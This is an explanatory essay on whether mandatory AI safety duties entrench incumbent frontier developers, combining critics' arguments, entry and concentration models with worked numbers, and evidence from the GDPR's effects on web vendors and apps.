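# Whether mandatory AI safety practices entrench incumbents, and whether that matters for safety

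## The two questions and the market they concern

Mandatory safety practices are legal duties for companies developing AI, meant to prevent serious harm from the most capable models. Critics object that the cost of compliance falls hardest on small companies and so protects the large ones already in the market. The objection also matters for safety, because a law that leaves fewer companies developing AI could defeat its own purpose if that concentration makes AI more dangerous.

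The duties differ in kind. A published safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Risk testing checks a model for those capabilities before customers or the company's own staff begin to use it. In an audit, an outside body examines whether the developer has kept to its framework or to a legal standard. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Developers use incident reports to tell a regulator that something has gone wrong. Some proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes plans in the US Congress for government approval before a model's release, for developers' liability when their models harm third parties, and for limits on how fast capabilities may grow.

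David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is among the best-known critics. In October 2025 he called Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). In November 2026 he argued that better-resourced organisations could absorb the cost of a proposed federal law more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The columnist Erick Erickson makes the same point in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026): "Audits are fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot." *AI Safety or Market Control?* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that even an investor in Anthropic, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale,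 has warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly.

Sacks does not reject every duty. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas in one draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected to the bill's coverage threshold, the level of revenue, assets or training compute above which a rule applies. The draft set it at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, which he thought was low enough to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

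### Two separate questions

The part of the critics' argument that concerns safety makes two claims. The first is that safety rules increase market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market, and the second is that this concentration affects how safe AI is.

Critics write far more about whether rules concentrate the market than about whether concentration affects safety. R Street's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* unusually also discusses the second question, though briefly. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, holds that liability, reputation and competition already give companies strong reasons to make safe products. If so, companies with fewer competitors would have less reason to do so. Others hold the opposite view, that competition itself endangers safety because a developer with a close rival has an incentive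 to cut safety work to keep pace. Economists and AI researchers call this race pressure, and it implies that a market with fewer rivals might be safer.

A rule's whole effect on risk can be written as a sum:

change in risk = direct effect + (change in concentration × effect of concentration on risk)

The direct effect is the duty's effect on the conduct of the companies it covers. A test that stops a dangerous model lowers risk regardless of who made the model. Critics worry about the product in brackets, which is zero if either of its factors is zero. If a rule does not change concentration, it can be judged without settling whether concentration is dangerous. If concentration does not affect risk, entrenchment may still raise prices or concentrate political power, but it is not a safety reason to oppose the rule.

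Suppose an approval requirement drives two weak developers out of the market and keeps one dangerous model from release. The requirement has entrenched the incumbents, the companies already established when it took effect. But it may still have reduced risk, if the harm from concentration is smaller than the benefit of stopping the model.

Now suppose that a law requires companies to publish documents they already publish. Nobody leaves the market or behaves differently, so the law leaves competition intact but fails as a safety measure. It can still do some good if it holds a company to a practice that the company would later have dropped. This case is plausible. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, compares American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state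 bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

### Costs, entry and the measurement of concentration

A variable cost grows with a company's output, while a fixed cost does not. Training an AI model is a fixed cost because the developer pays for it once, whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Running the model to answer users' requests, called inference, is a variable cost.

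Many safety duties create a fixed compliance cost, since writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million. In R Street's example, a $2 million compliance burden equals 0.2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 20% for a startup with $10 million. Erickson, in a column in The Patriot Post, favours liability over audits because the cost of liability scales with what a product does, although a large judgment that a rich company would survive could still bankrupt a small one.

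A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that a newcomer must overcome before it can compete. Whether a compliance cost keeps anyone out depends on the marginal entrant, the company that would find it only just worthwhile to enter or stay in the market. A $2 million compliance bill will deter a startup that expects to earn $1 million, but not one that expects to earn $50 million.

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of five equal companies scores 5 × 20², or 2,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

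If five companies hold 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% of a market, its HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 2,950. If a new rule drives out the two smallest companies, and their customers move to the other three in proportion to size, the shares become 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, and the HHI rises to about 3,580. The increase comes from the growth of the remaining companies, since the two that left had contributed only 50 points in total. The HHI does not capture the loss of companies that a rule discouraged from ever starting, because they have no market share before or after the rule.

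### The frontier market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (the Alphabet subsidiary that makes Gemini) lead the market for the most capable AI models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* at the start of December that all three had asked for strict limits on AI on the same day. Companies like these, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, are called frontier developers.

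Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. Meta is one, and Erickson's column puts its open models about four months behind the best closed ones, though any such estimate depends on the tests used. Chinese developers also put pressure on the leaders. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) connects the big American companies' warnings about risk with the fact that they are losing their commercial edge to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

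Some of the companies trailing the leaders in AI are large and far more profitable than the leaders. According to The Patriot Post, Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026, while Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2025. These figures call for some caution because Erickson acknowledges that Claude wrote nearly all of the column, but the gap is large enough to complicate the critics' picture. Meta could easily pay a compliance bill that would bankrupt a startup, and a Chinese company that offers its models as free downloads may be largely beyond the reach of American law. A fixed compliance cost would most affect startups that train their own, less capable models.

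Market shares are harder to measure, because the companies own parts of one another and rely on one another's products. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) report that OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI in 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares give an HHI of 2,470, and the remaining 24% could add at most 576 points. But Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models. Counting the two as a single supplier, with 69% of the market, almost doubles the minimum HHI, to 4,810. Anthropic presents the same difficulty, because its investors include Amazon and Alphabet, which owns one of Anthropic's two main rivals.

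### Why the market concentrates without a safety law

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency towards concentration to developers' cost structure. A developer first pays for pre-training, the long and expensive process that produces a general model. It then pays a smaller fixed cost to adapt the model to each area of use, and a low variable cost to run it. High fixed costs and low variable costs produce economies of scale, because each additional customer reduces the average training cost per customer. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, since the same model can edit prose, check computer code and answer questions about health.

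The fixed cost of developing a leading model was growing fast when Korinek and Vipra wrote. They cited estimates of $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about $630 million for Google DeepMind's first Gemini, roughly three quarters of which went on computing power. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Korinek and Vipra noted that a simple extrapolation gives a $1 trillion model around the end of the decade, but warned that the trend might not last.

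Several scarce inputs strengthen the effect. Nvidia supplied an estimated 98% of the graphics chips in data centres in early 2024, so developers were competing for chips from almost a single company. Large technology companies hold private data that newcomers lack, and by early 2024 most American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software. Few researchers know how to build a leading model, and competition for them raises their pay. This last point comes from *Neural Network Effects*, which the same two researchers wrote for the Institute for New Economic Thinking to summarise a later paper. They add that an early lead can grow, because better models attract more users, whose data help to improve the next model. A company may also use its best AI to develop a successor faster.

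Both works also describe fierce price competition, with the leading developers charging little more than the variable cost of running their models. This is weak evidence against concentration, because such low prices are hard to sustain in an industry with large fixed costs. A price equal to variable cost leaves nothing to pay for training, so investors or parent companies have to cover the difference. If they stop, the developers they fund will leave the market or sell themselves to a rival. Korinek and Vipra expected the market to settle into two tiers, with a few well-funded companies at the top and strong competition among the makers of less advanced models, and the market of late 2026 looks much like that.

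The market has not been closed to newcomers, though. In Korinek and Vipra's February 2024 comparison of seven developers, only Google DeepMind matched OpenAI on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic came sixth, and the spending data for 2023 placed it among the "others". Less than three years later, it is one of the leaders. Companies entered even faster below the top. According to INET, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024.

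That count measures progress towards a fixed mark, GPT-4, which was by then 19 months old. A better algorithm lets a developer reach a given capability with less computing power, which helps companies that only want to match last year's best model. It helps less if a company wants to lead, because the existing leaders can use the same algorithm and put the computing power they save into a stronger model. The effect on the market therefore depends largely on how quickly methods spread, and Korinek and Vipra note that Google and others began to withhold technical details after the release of ChatGPT. Falling prices are weaker evidence that new companies can enter the market. OpenAI cut the cost of generating text by 92% between March 2023 and October 2024, but that does not by itself make a model cheaper to train.

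An unregulated market is not necessarily an open one. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) blame the absence of rules for new extremes of concentration in search engines, app stores and cloud computing. They are arguing for a new federal agency, and the history they cite cannot show that regulation would have kept those markets open. But it does show that a safety law's effect on concentration should be compared with the concentration that would have arisen without the law.

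Anthropic's losses give a rough idea of the existing barrier to entry. If the figures in The Patriot Post are about right, investors had to cover at least $10 billion in losses as the company worked its way to the front of the market. R Street's illustrative compliance bill of $2 million is 0.02% of that. Actual compliance may cost many times more and still be small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. But it could be a large expense for a company training a modest model for a few million dollars, so the law's coverage threshold matters a great deal to such a company.

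## How a fixed compliance cost changes the number of firms

Economists often model entry in two stages. Firms first decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter a market, and those that enter then compete for customers. The model predicts the largest number of firms at which what each earns from competing still covers the fixed cost. A compliance duty adds to that cost, so it can reduce the number of firms. But a small duty may have no effect on the number, because it can only fall by whole firms.

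### The free-entry model

The simplest version is the Cournot model, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. The firms are identical, and here they pay nothing to serve an additional customer. AUEB's *Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes from Athens University of Economics and Business, uses a straight-line demand curve:

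p = 1 − X/S

Here p is the price, X is the total quantity sold and S is the size of the market. If p is in dollars, customers take S units when the product is free and none when it costs $1.

A firm that sells x units earns x(1 − X/S). Selling one more unit brings in the price, 1 − X/S, but also lowers the price of everything the firm already sells, which costs it x/S. The firm expands until the two effects cancel:

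1 − X/S − x/S = 0

Because the firms are identical, X equals nx. Substituting this gives x = S/(n + 1) and a price of 1/(n + 1). Multiplying quantity by price gives each firm's profit before its fixed cost:

profit = S/(n + 1)²

If F is the fixed cost, firms keep entering while S/(n + 1)² is at least F. The number of firms is therefore √(S/F) − 1, rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose that S is $40 billion and F is $1 billion. The formula gives 5.32, so five firms enter. Each earns $1.11 billion before paying its fixed cost. A sixth firm would lower that to $0.82 billion, which is less than F. A compliance cost removes the fifth firm only if it exceeds about $111 million per firm.

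| Firms in the market | Price | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Compliance cost per firm above which one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.17 | $1.11 billion | $111 million |
| 4 | $0.20 | $1.60 billion | $600 million |
| 3 | $0.25 | $2.50 billion | $1.50 billion |
| 2 | $0.33 | $4.44 billion | $3.44 billion |

When the fifth firm exits, the HHI rises from 2,000 to 2,500 and the price by 20%. Its exit also protects the remaining four, because the duty would have to cost more than $600 million before another left.

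These numbers depend on the Cournot model, but a higher fixed cost also reduces the number of firms in other models. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) reviews models with identical products, varied products and cartels. In all of them profit per firm falls as firms enter, so a higher fixed cost means fewer firms and a larger market means more. Tougher price competition also reduces the number of firms a market can support. In an extreme case that *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) takes from earlier work, firms sell identical products and compete only on price, and any fixed cost leaves a monopoly. AI developers have been charging little more than their variable costs, so the Cournot model may overestimate how many of them the market can support.

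### Why the slack of the marginal entrant matters

The $111 million is the fifth firm's slack, the profit it has left after paying its fixed cost. Slack can vary widely between markets that look alike. With S at $40 billion, five firms will enter if F is anywhere between $816 million and $1.11 billion, so each firm's slack could be anywhere from almost nothing to $295 million. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* derives the upper limit on slack from the profit that the next entrant would have made.

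A duty that costs each firm $50 million, or 4.5% of its revenue, removes a firm if F is $1.1 billion, because the slack is only $11 million. If F is $900 million, the slack is $211 million and no firm leaves. The average burden is the same in both cases, so a survey of compliance costs is not enough to predict the effect on concentration. If we know only that the market holds five firms, and treat every possible value of F as equally likely, the chance that a $50 million duty removes one is 50/295, or 17%. For the $2 million burden in R Street's example, the chance is less than 1%.

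It is hard to observe how much extra cost a real AI developer could absorb before leaving the market, because the leading developers lose money and their investors fund them in the expectation of future profits. A compliance cost that looks trivial next to a training budget could still matter to a company whose investors are already close to giving up.

Market growth can also hide the effect. The number of firms depends on the ratio of F to S, so a $200 million duty leaves room for only four firms in a $40 billion market, but for five again once the market reaches $43.2 billion. If the market grows by that 8% while the law is taking effect, no firm leaves. The law then delays the entry of another firm, which a count of firms before and after the law would miss.

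Free entry can bring in too many firms, because a new firm takes part of its sales from rivals and duplicates their fixed costs, so losing a firm is not always an economic loss. In an example from AUEB, seven firms enter a market that would be best served by three. If a duty costing just above $111 million removes the fifth firm in the $40 billion market, customers lose about $1.1 billion and the firms' combined net profit rises by $1.4 billion. Polo notes that this result can reverse when products differ, because customers gain from more variety.

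### Unequal firms, variable costs and delay

The firms in the model are identical, and all of them barely break even. In a more realistic market, a few efficient leaders earn more and compete with a fringe of small firms that just break even. Polo explains that in this case small firms enter until their profit is zero, which sets the market price, and the price then determines what the leaders earn.

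Suppose S is still $40 billion and three leaders have no variable cost, while each small firm has a variable cost of 10 cents per unit and a fixed cost of $100 million. The small firms break even at a price of 15 cents. At that price, the market has room for eight of them, and each leader earns $900 million before its fixed cost.

Now a law requires each firm to spend $44 million on compliance. The small firms need a price of 16 cents to break even, and only six can stay in the market. At the higher price each leader earns $1,024 million, $124 million more than before, so it is $80 million better off after paying for compliance.

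If the law exempts the small firms, their break-even price stays at 15 cents, all eight remain, and each leader loses $44 million. The same duty can therefore benefit or hurt the leaders, depending on the coverage threshold. A later section examines actual thresholds.

Some duties, such as monitoring how customers use a model, cost more as sales grow. These are easier on the marginal entrant because firms can pass much of the cost on to customers. With five identical firms, a cost per unit raises the price by five sixths of that cost. The fifth firm in the original example leaves only when the duty exceeds about 5.1 cents per unit, when each firm is paying about $325 million a year. A fixed duty would drive it out at $111 million a year. Customers lose more from the variable cost, though, because it raises the price even if no firm leaves.

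Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds the same contrast in AI pricing. A fee per use reduces how much an AI developer's customers produce, while a flat subscription does not. In his model, one developer supplies several competing companies, and a legal minimum level of safety raises investment in safety. A strict minimum also cuts profits, perhaps by enough to drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks, which are the main target of frontier safety law.

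Compliance budgets may leave out the cost of delay. Suppose a rule makes developers wait six months for approval of a new model. A startup with $30 million in cash, no product on sale and expenses of $3 million a month would use up 60% of its cash while it waited. An incumbent might miss out on $600 million in extra revenue over the same period, but it could keep selling its old model.

The cost of capital widens the difference. If the $1.11 billion profit in the original example arrives a year late, investors who require a 10% return will value it at $1.01 billion, which still covers the $1 billion fixed cost. Investors who require 20%, as they might from a risky startup, will value it at $0.93 billion and won't fund entry. A delay that applies only to the most capable models would have the opposite effect, since weaker developers could use the time to catch up.

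### Money already spent and spending races

A sunk cost is one that a company cannot recover by leaving the market. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a steel plant that has no other use and that nobody else will buy. A completed training run is similar, because the computing time is gone.

Sunk costs protect incumbents from a new compliance cost. Once each of the five firms has spent its $1 billion, it will stay as long as its $1.11 billion profit covers compliance, which could cost up to ten times the original $111 million. A newcomer has not yet spent the $1 billion, so a compliance cost of $111 million is enough to deter it from replacing an incumbent that fails. A law that costs each firm between $111 million and $1.11 billion would therefore have no visible effect at first, but would slowly concentrate the market as firms failed and were not replaced.

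This protection probably doesn't last long for AI developers, because models go out of date quickly. An incumbent deciding whether to train a new model faces much the same choice as an entrant, although the incumbent already has customers and experienced staff.

Vickers (1989), in *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium*, found that the Cournot model is consistent with a wide range of numbers of firms if fixed costs are not sunk, meaning that firms can recover them when they leave the market. Recoverable costs also make entry a stronger threat to incumbents. Polo explains that a monopolist would have to keep its price close to average cost if another company could enter, undercut it and leave with all its money. A company cannot resell an audit or a safety framework, so a compliance duty weakens this threat, though only slightly if training is already a much larger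 sunk cost.

Technology or law sets the fixed costs discussed so far, but companies also choose to spend more to overtake one another. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. According to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), he studied European food processing, where the main such cost was advertising. His later work applied the idea to research and development.

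Polo illustrates the argument with a simple model in which a firm's market share depends on its share of total spending:

share of firm i = Aᵢ^γ / (A₁^γ + A₂^γ + … + Aₙ^γ)

γ measures how strongly customers respond to a firm's spending, A. If γ is 1 or less, the number of firms keeps growing with the market. If γ is between 1 and 2, the number of firms cannot exceed γ/(γ − 1), however large the market becomes.

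To see why, suppose that firms compete for $40 billion of sales revenue, after variable costs, and that γ is 1.25. With four firms in the market, each collects $10 billion and spends $9.375 billion of it on the race, leaving $625 million for other fixed costs. With five, each collects $8 billion and spends all of it on the race. If the market doubles, the spending doubles too, and a fifth firm still has nothing left for other fixed costs.

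This fits frontier AI well, because developers have been spending more on training as the market grows. It also suggests that compliance costs matter less there over time. If the market doubles, each of the four firms is left with $1.25 billion, so a fixed compliance cost becomes easier to afford, while the spending race continues to limit the number of firms. Early on, though, the race uses up money that could have paid for compliance.

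A rule that limited spending in the race could allow more firms to enter the market. If a law capped each firm's spending at $5 billion, the $40 billion market could support seven firms, each with $714 million left for other fixed costs. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on the growth of AI capabilities, which might have this effect if they led developers to spend less. Such limits might also preserve the leaders' existing advantage, which the model omits because it treats all firms as equal.

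### Raising rivals' costs on purpose

An incumbent that gains from a compliance cost has a reason to ask for one. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to bankrupt its competitors and may never recover the money. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves, because rivals with higher costs sell less and the company can raise its own price or take their customers. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals and cost the company that wants it almost nothing.

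Their model has a dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's original output, it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. In the model, the price rises because the small firms' variable costs rise. A fixed cost does not change how much a firm wants to sell, so it raises the price only by removing a competitor or keeping one out.

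Hviid and Olczak showed that a firm can gain by raising every firm's fixed cost, including its own, if this removes one rival and the firm itself stays. They give regulatory compliance as an example of such a cost. The result requires that each additional competitor reduce profit per firm by less than the one before, which is true in most standard models. In the $40 billion market, a duty that costs each firm just over $111 million removes the fifth firm and raises each remaining firm's net profit from $111 million to $489 million.

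The strategy raises the survivors' profits only if the duty costs between $111 million and $489 million. A $50 million duty removes nobody and cuts each firm's profit to $61 million, while a $550 million duty removes one firm but costs the survivors more than they gain. Even within the range, the five firms are identical, so a company lobbying for the duty must be confident that it will not be the one to leave. The decision is easier for a leader with a weak fringe of competitors, which in the earlier example gained $80 million from a duty of only $44 million.

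An incumbent's support for a cheap duty is therefore not enough to show that it wants to exclude competitors. We would also need to know whether the law covers those competitors and how close they are to leaving the market. Hviid and Olczak nevertheless advise regulators to be wary of companies that seem to argue against their own interests. They describe another possible motive. Firms with large sunk costs may stay in the market after a cost increase and recover the money by competing less fiercely, which would raise prices without changing the number of firms.

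### Forces that help entrants

A safety standard can help an unknown company enter the market. A bank choosing an AI supplier can judge an established developer by its record but may have no way to check a startup's assurances. If the startup passes an audit the bank trusts, it can win business that would otherwise have gone to the incumbent. A $20 million audit would make entry easier if it brought the startup more than $20 million in extra profit. This benefit depends on customers taking the standard seriously, and a good voluntary certificate might provide the same benefit without a law.

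Disclosure duties can also help newcomers by making it easier for customers to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an incumbent developer, a later entrant and a company that adapts their models for its own product. If the incumbent has to publish tools and information that also work with other models, the adapting company can move to the entrant at lower cost. But the incumbent may respond by raising its price early on, since it no longer expects to keep the customer, and this can leave everyone worse off overall. The modelled mandate requires full openness, which goes much further than publishing a safety framework, so ordinary safety disclosures are likely to have little effect on switching.

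Entrants may benefit most when the rules or the public are less strict with them than with incumbents. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models this advantage in terms of data. Two companies train simple statistical models, and each chooses how many of its training examples teach the most useful answer and how many teach the safest one. The two answers differ, so teaching safety makes the model somewhat less useful. Each company must meet a safety requirement to avoid damage to its reputation, and the incumbent's requirement is stricter because regulators and the public watch it more closely. Customers choose the more useful model.

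Even if the incumbent has unlimited data, the entrant needs only a finite amount to match its usefulness. The incumbent gives up some usefulness for safety, and more data cannot restore it, so an entrant with no safety requirement only has to make its own errors smaller than that loss. If the loss is G, the data the entrant needs is proportional to G^(−1/ν), where ν measures how quickly errors fall as data grows. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν to be 0.34, an estimate from real language models, so halving G means that the entrant needs almost eight times as much data.

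When the incumbent's data is limited, the advantage depends on how much it has. If it has little, the entrant needs about the same amount. As the incumbent's dataset grows, the entrant's requirement rises more slowly, roughly as the 0.75 power of the incumbent's data, and eventually stops rising. In the middle of this range, if the incumbent has ten times as much data, the entrant needs only about 5.6 times as much.

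A law that holds both companies to the same safety standard removes this advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the advantage by D, the difference in how much usefulness the two companies would lose to safety if both had unlimited data. Halving D multiplies the amount of data the entrant needs by almost eight when D is large, and by about 15 when D is smaller. Under equal safety requirements, D is zero and the entrant needs as much data as the incumbent, so no finite amount is enough to match an incumbent with unlimited data.

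This happens even if compliance is free, so it is a separate barrier from the fixed cost in the Cournot model. But a legal minimum may not remove all of the entrant's advantage. If public pressure already holds the incumbent above the minimum, an entrant that only has to obey the law can still put more of its training into usefulness.

Keeping the advantage means that the entrant succeeds by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom on safety, and leave open how a regulator should balance safety against competition. The advantage depends on their assumption that safety and usefulness conflict. It shrinks as the two goals become more alike, and Tsoy assumes that more safety training does not make a model any less useful. If Tsoy's assumption is closer to the truth, an exemption still spares an entrant the cost of compliance, but gives its model no advantage in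 quality.

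## What the GDPR did to concentration among technology firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European Union privacy law, enforceable since 25 May 2018. It limits how companies anywhere in the world collect, share and use the personal data of people in the EU, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The most direct evidence of its effect on concentration concerns web technology vendors, which supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video players and similar services.

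### Websites and their vendors

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) followed more than 27,000 websites drawn from lists of the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. The researchers' software opened each homepage and recorded which vendors' servers the browser contacted. The browser appeared to be in France, so the websites had reason to treat it as a European visitor. The software scanned the sites once in the two days before enforcement began and 13 times afterwards, up to early December 2018.

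The researchers compared each website with itself before and after the deadline. They could not find a sound control group, because the law also covers websites outside the EU that target Europeans, and some websites may have changed how they treated all their visitors. The effect of another event in the same week could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the law. The timing makes this unlikely, since about three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline and nothing similar happened in the rest of the year. The later scans are harder to interpret, because websites had been adding vendors for years and would probably have continued without the law.

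One week after the deadline, the average website had cut its number of vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The vendor market had also become more concentrated, with the HHI up 17%, from 146 to 171. Johnson and colleagues defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors, so a vendor gained share if websites dropped it less often than its rivals.

Those levels are very low because they are calculated as if all vendors competed in a single market. An advertising exchange does not compete with a video host, so the results for separate categories are more informative. Four categories accounted for 94% of the links that the researchers could classify, and concentration rose in all four.

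| Vendor category | Vendors per website, after one week | HHI before | HHI after one week | Change in HHI after one week | Change in HHI by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

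Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9% and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%, while the HHI calculated without the two companies fell slightly. Both companies still lost customers. Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78.3% of websites to 72.0%, a relative drop of 8%, about half the average for all vendors.

Across the whole market, the increase had largely disappeared by December. Websites used about as many vendors as before the deadline, and the HHI was back near its starting level. Advertising was the main exception, with 6.3% fewer vendors per website and an HHI still 6.3% higher. Many of the vendors that lost customers in May gained little from the recovery. Websites restored only a third of the links they had broken, and most of the growth came from new links to other existing vendors.

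Weak enforcement may partly explain the recovery, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. Johnson and colleagues also examined two later periods when legal pressure probably rose. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a revised system for recording users' consent, and in spring 2021 the French regulator set a deadline for enforcing its rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Vendor use fell and concentration rose both times, so the 2018 pattern is less likely to have been a coincidence.

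*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result with a longer record. It followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the deadline to six months after, which made it possible to check for earlier trends. All vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and visitor statistics. Less popular websites made the largest cuts in vendors. Websites outside the EU that served people outside the EU also used fewer vendors, although the law did not apply to them.

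### Why websites kept the large vendors

In the free-entry model, a compliance cost drives small firms out of the market by making them unprofitable, but hardly any web vendors left in 2018. The largest vendor to disappear completely from websites with mainly European audiences had served only 101 of those sites. Vendors that left over the whole period had accounted for about 2% of links, and new vendors added about as many.

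Concentration rose because websites cut vendors and usually kept the large ones. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In the same situation, they kept Google Analytics over a rival in its category 93.5% of the time, and Facebook 87.2% of the time.

The GDPR gave websites a reason to choose their vendors carefully. Peukert and colleagues explain that a website must make sure its vendors comply with the GDPR, and that users can sue the website for damage a vendor causes by breaking the law. A small vendor could therefore comply fully and still lose a customer that couldn't easily verify its compliance.

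An older theory held that internet users would increase concentration by consenting more readily to share data with companies they knew. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this. The HHI rose by the same 25 points among websites that used a standard consent or cookie-notice tool and among those that did not.

It is harder to establish why websites preferred large vendors. They may have thought them legally safer, or they may simply have kept the vendors that earned them the most money. In an earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) modelled a website's expected profit as

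(1 − φ − 0.04α) × revenue − payments to vendors

Here φ is the share of revenue that the website spends on the goods it sells, and α is the website's estimate of the probability that it will be fined. The model sets the fine at 4% of revenue. Vendors raise the website's revenue, but when α is higher, the website expects to keep less of the increase. It therefore buys less from vendors, the vendors with the highest costs lose all their business, and the market becomes more concentrated. In this model, the risk of a fine doesn't depend on which vendors the website uses, so large vendors do better only because they have lower costs.

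This mechanism alone looks too weak to explain the fall in vendors. Many websites earn their money from advertising and have no goods to pay for, so their φ is zero. If such a website starts with 14.5 vendors, the model's formula implies that it would drop only about 2% to 4% of them even if a fine were certain. The actual fall was 15% overall and 24% in advertising. Websites probably believed that dropping vendors would also make a fine less likely, an effect the model leaves out.

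Other evidence also suggests legal caution. The HHI rose by 19.3% among vendors likely to use personal data and by only 5.6% among the rest, although a preference for better products should have affected both groups. Websites with a small European audience cut about twice as many vendors as those with a mostly European one. This makes sense if these websites feared a fine based on worldwide revenue, since they had little European business to lose by being cautious.

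But caution can only be part of the explanation. In 2018, Google and Facebook had not joined the advertising industry's standard system for passing on users' consent, so websites had to do extra work to keep them. Most did, which suggests that they valued the services highly. Johnson and colleagues do not claim to separate this motive from caution. A small supplier loses the customer in either case, but a trusted certificate could overcome the customer's legal worries, while it would not make up for an inferior product.

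### The disappearance of apps

The GDPR may have had a larger effect on very small companies. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but the number rose to 600,000 around the time the law took effect. About a third of available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

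The apps that disappeared together accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage. If their users moved to the remaining apps in proportion to size, each remaining app's share would grow by 3.4% and the HHI would rise by at most 7%. A market can therefore lose a third of its products without becoming much more concentrated.

The fall in new apps matters more for competition, because some of the missing apps would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the added cost prevented some successful apps as well as unpromising ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate from these results that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

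This estimate depends on whether the GDPR caused the changes, which is doubtful for the apps that disappeared. Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries that differ from the EU in culture or language, including India, Japan and Russia. The law may have affected developers everywhere, since many sell to Europeans, but another cause could produce the same pattern.

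A response from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposes one. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support a recent version of its software, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. Google's app store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps. Its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

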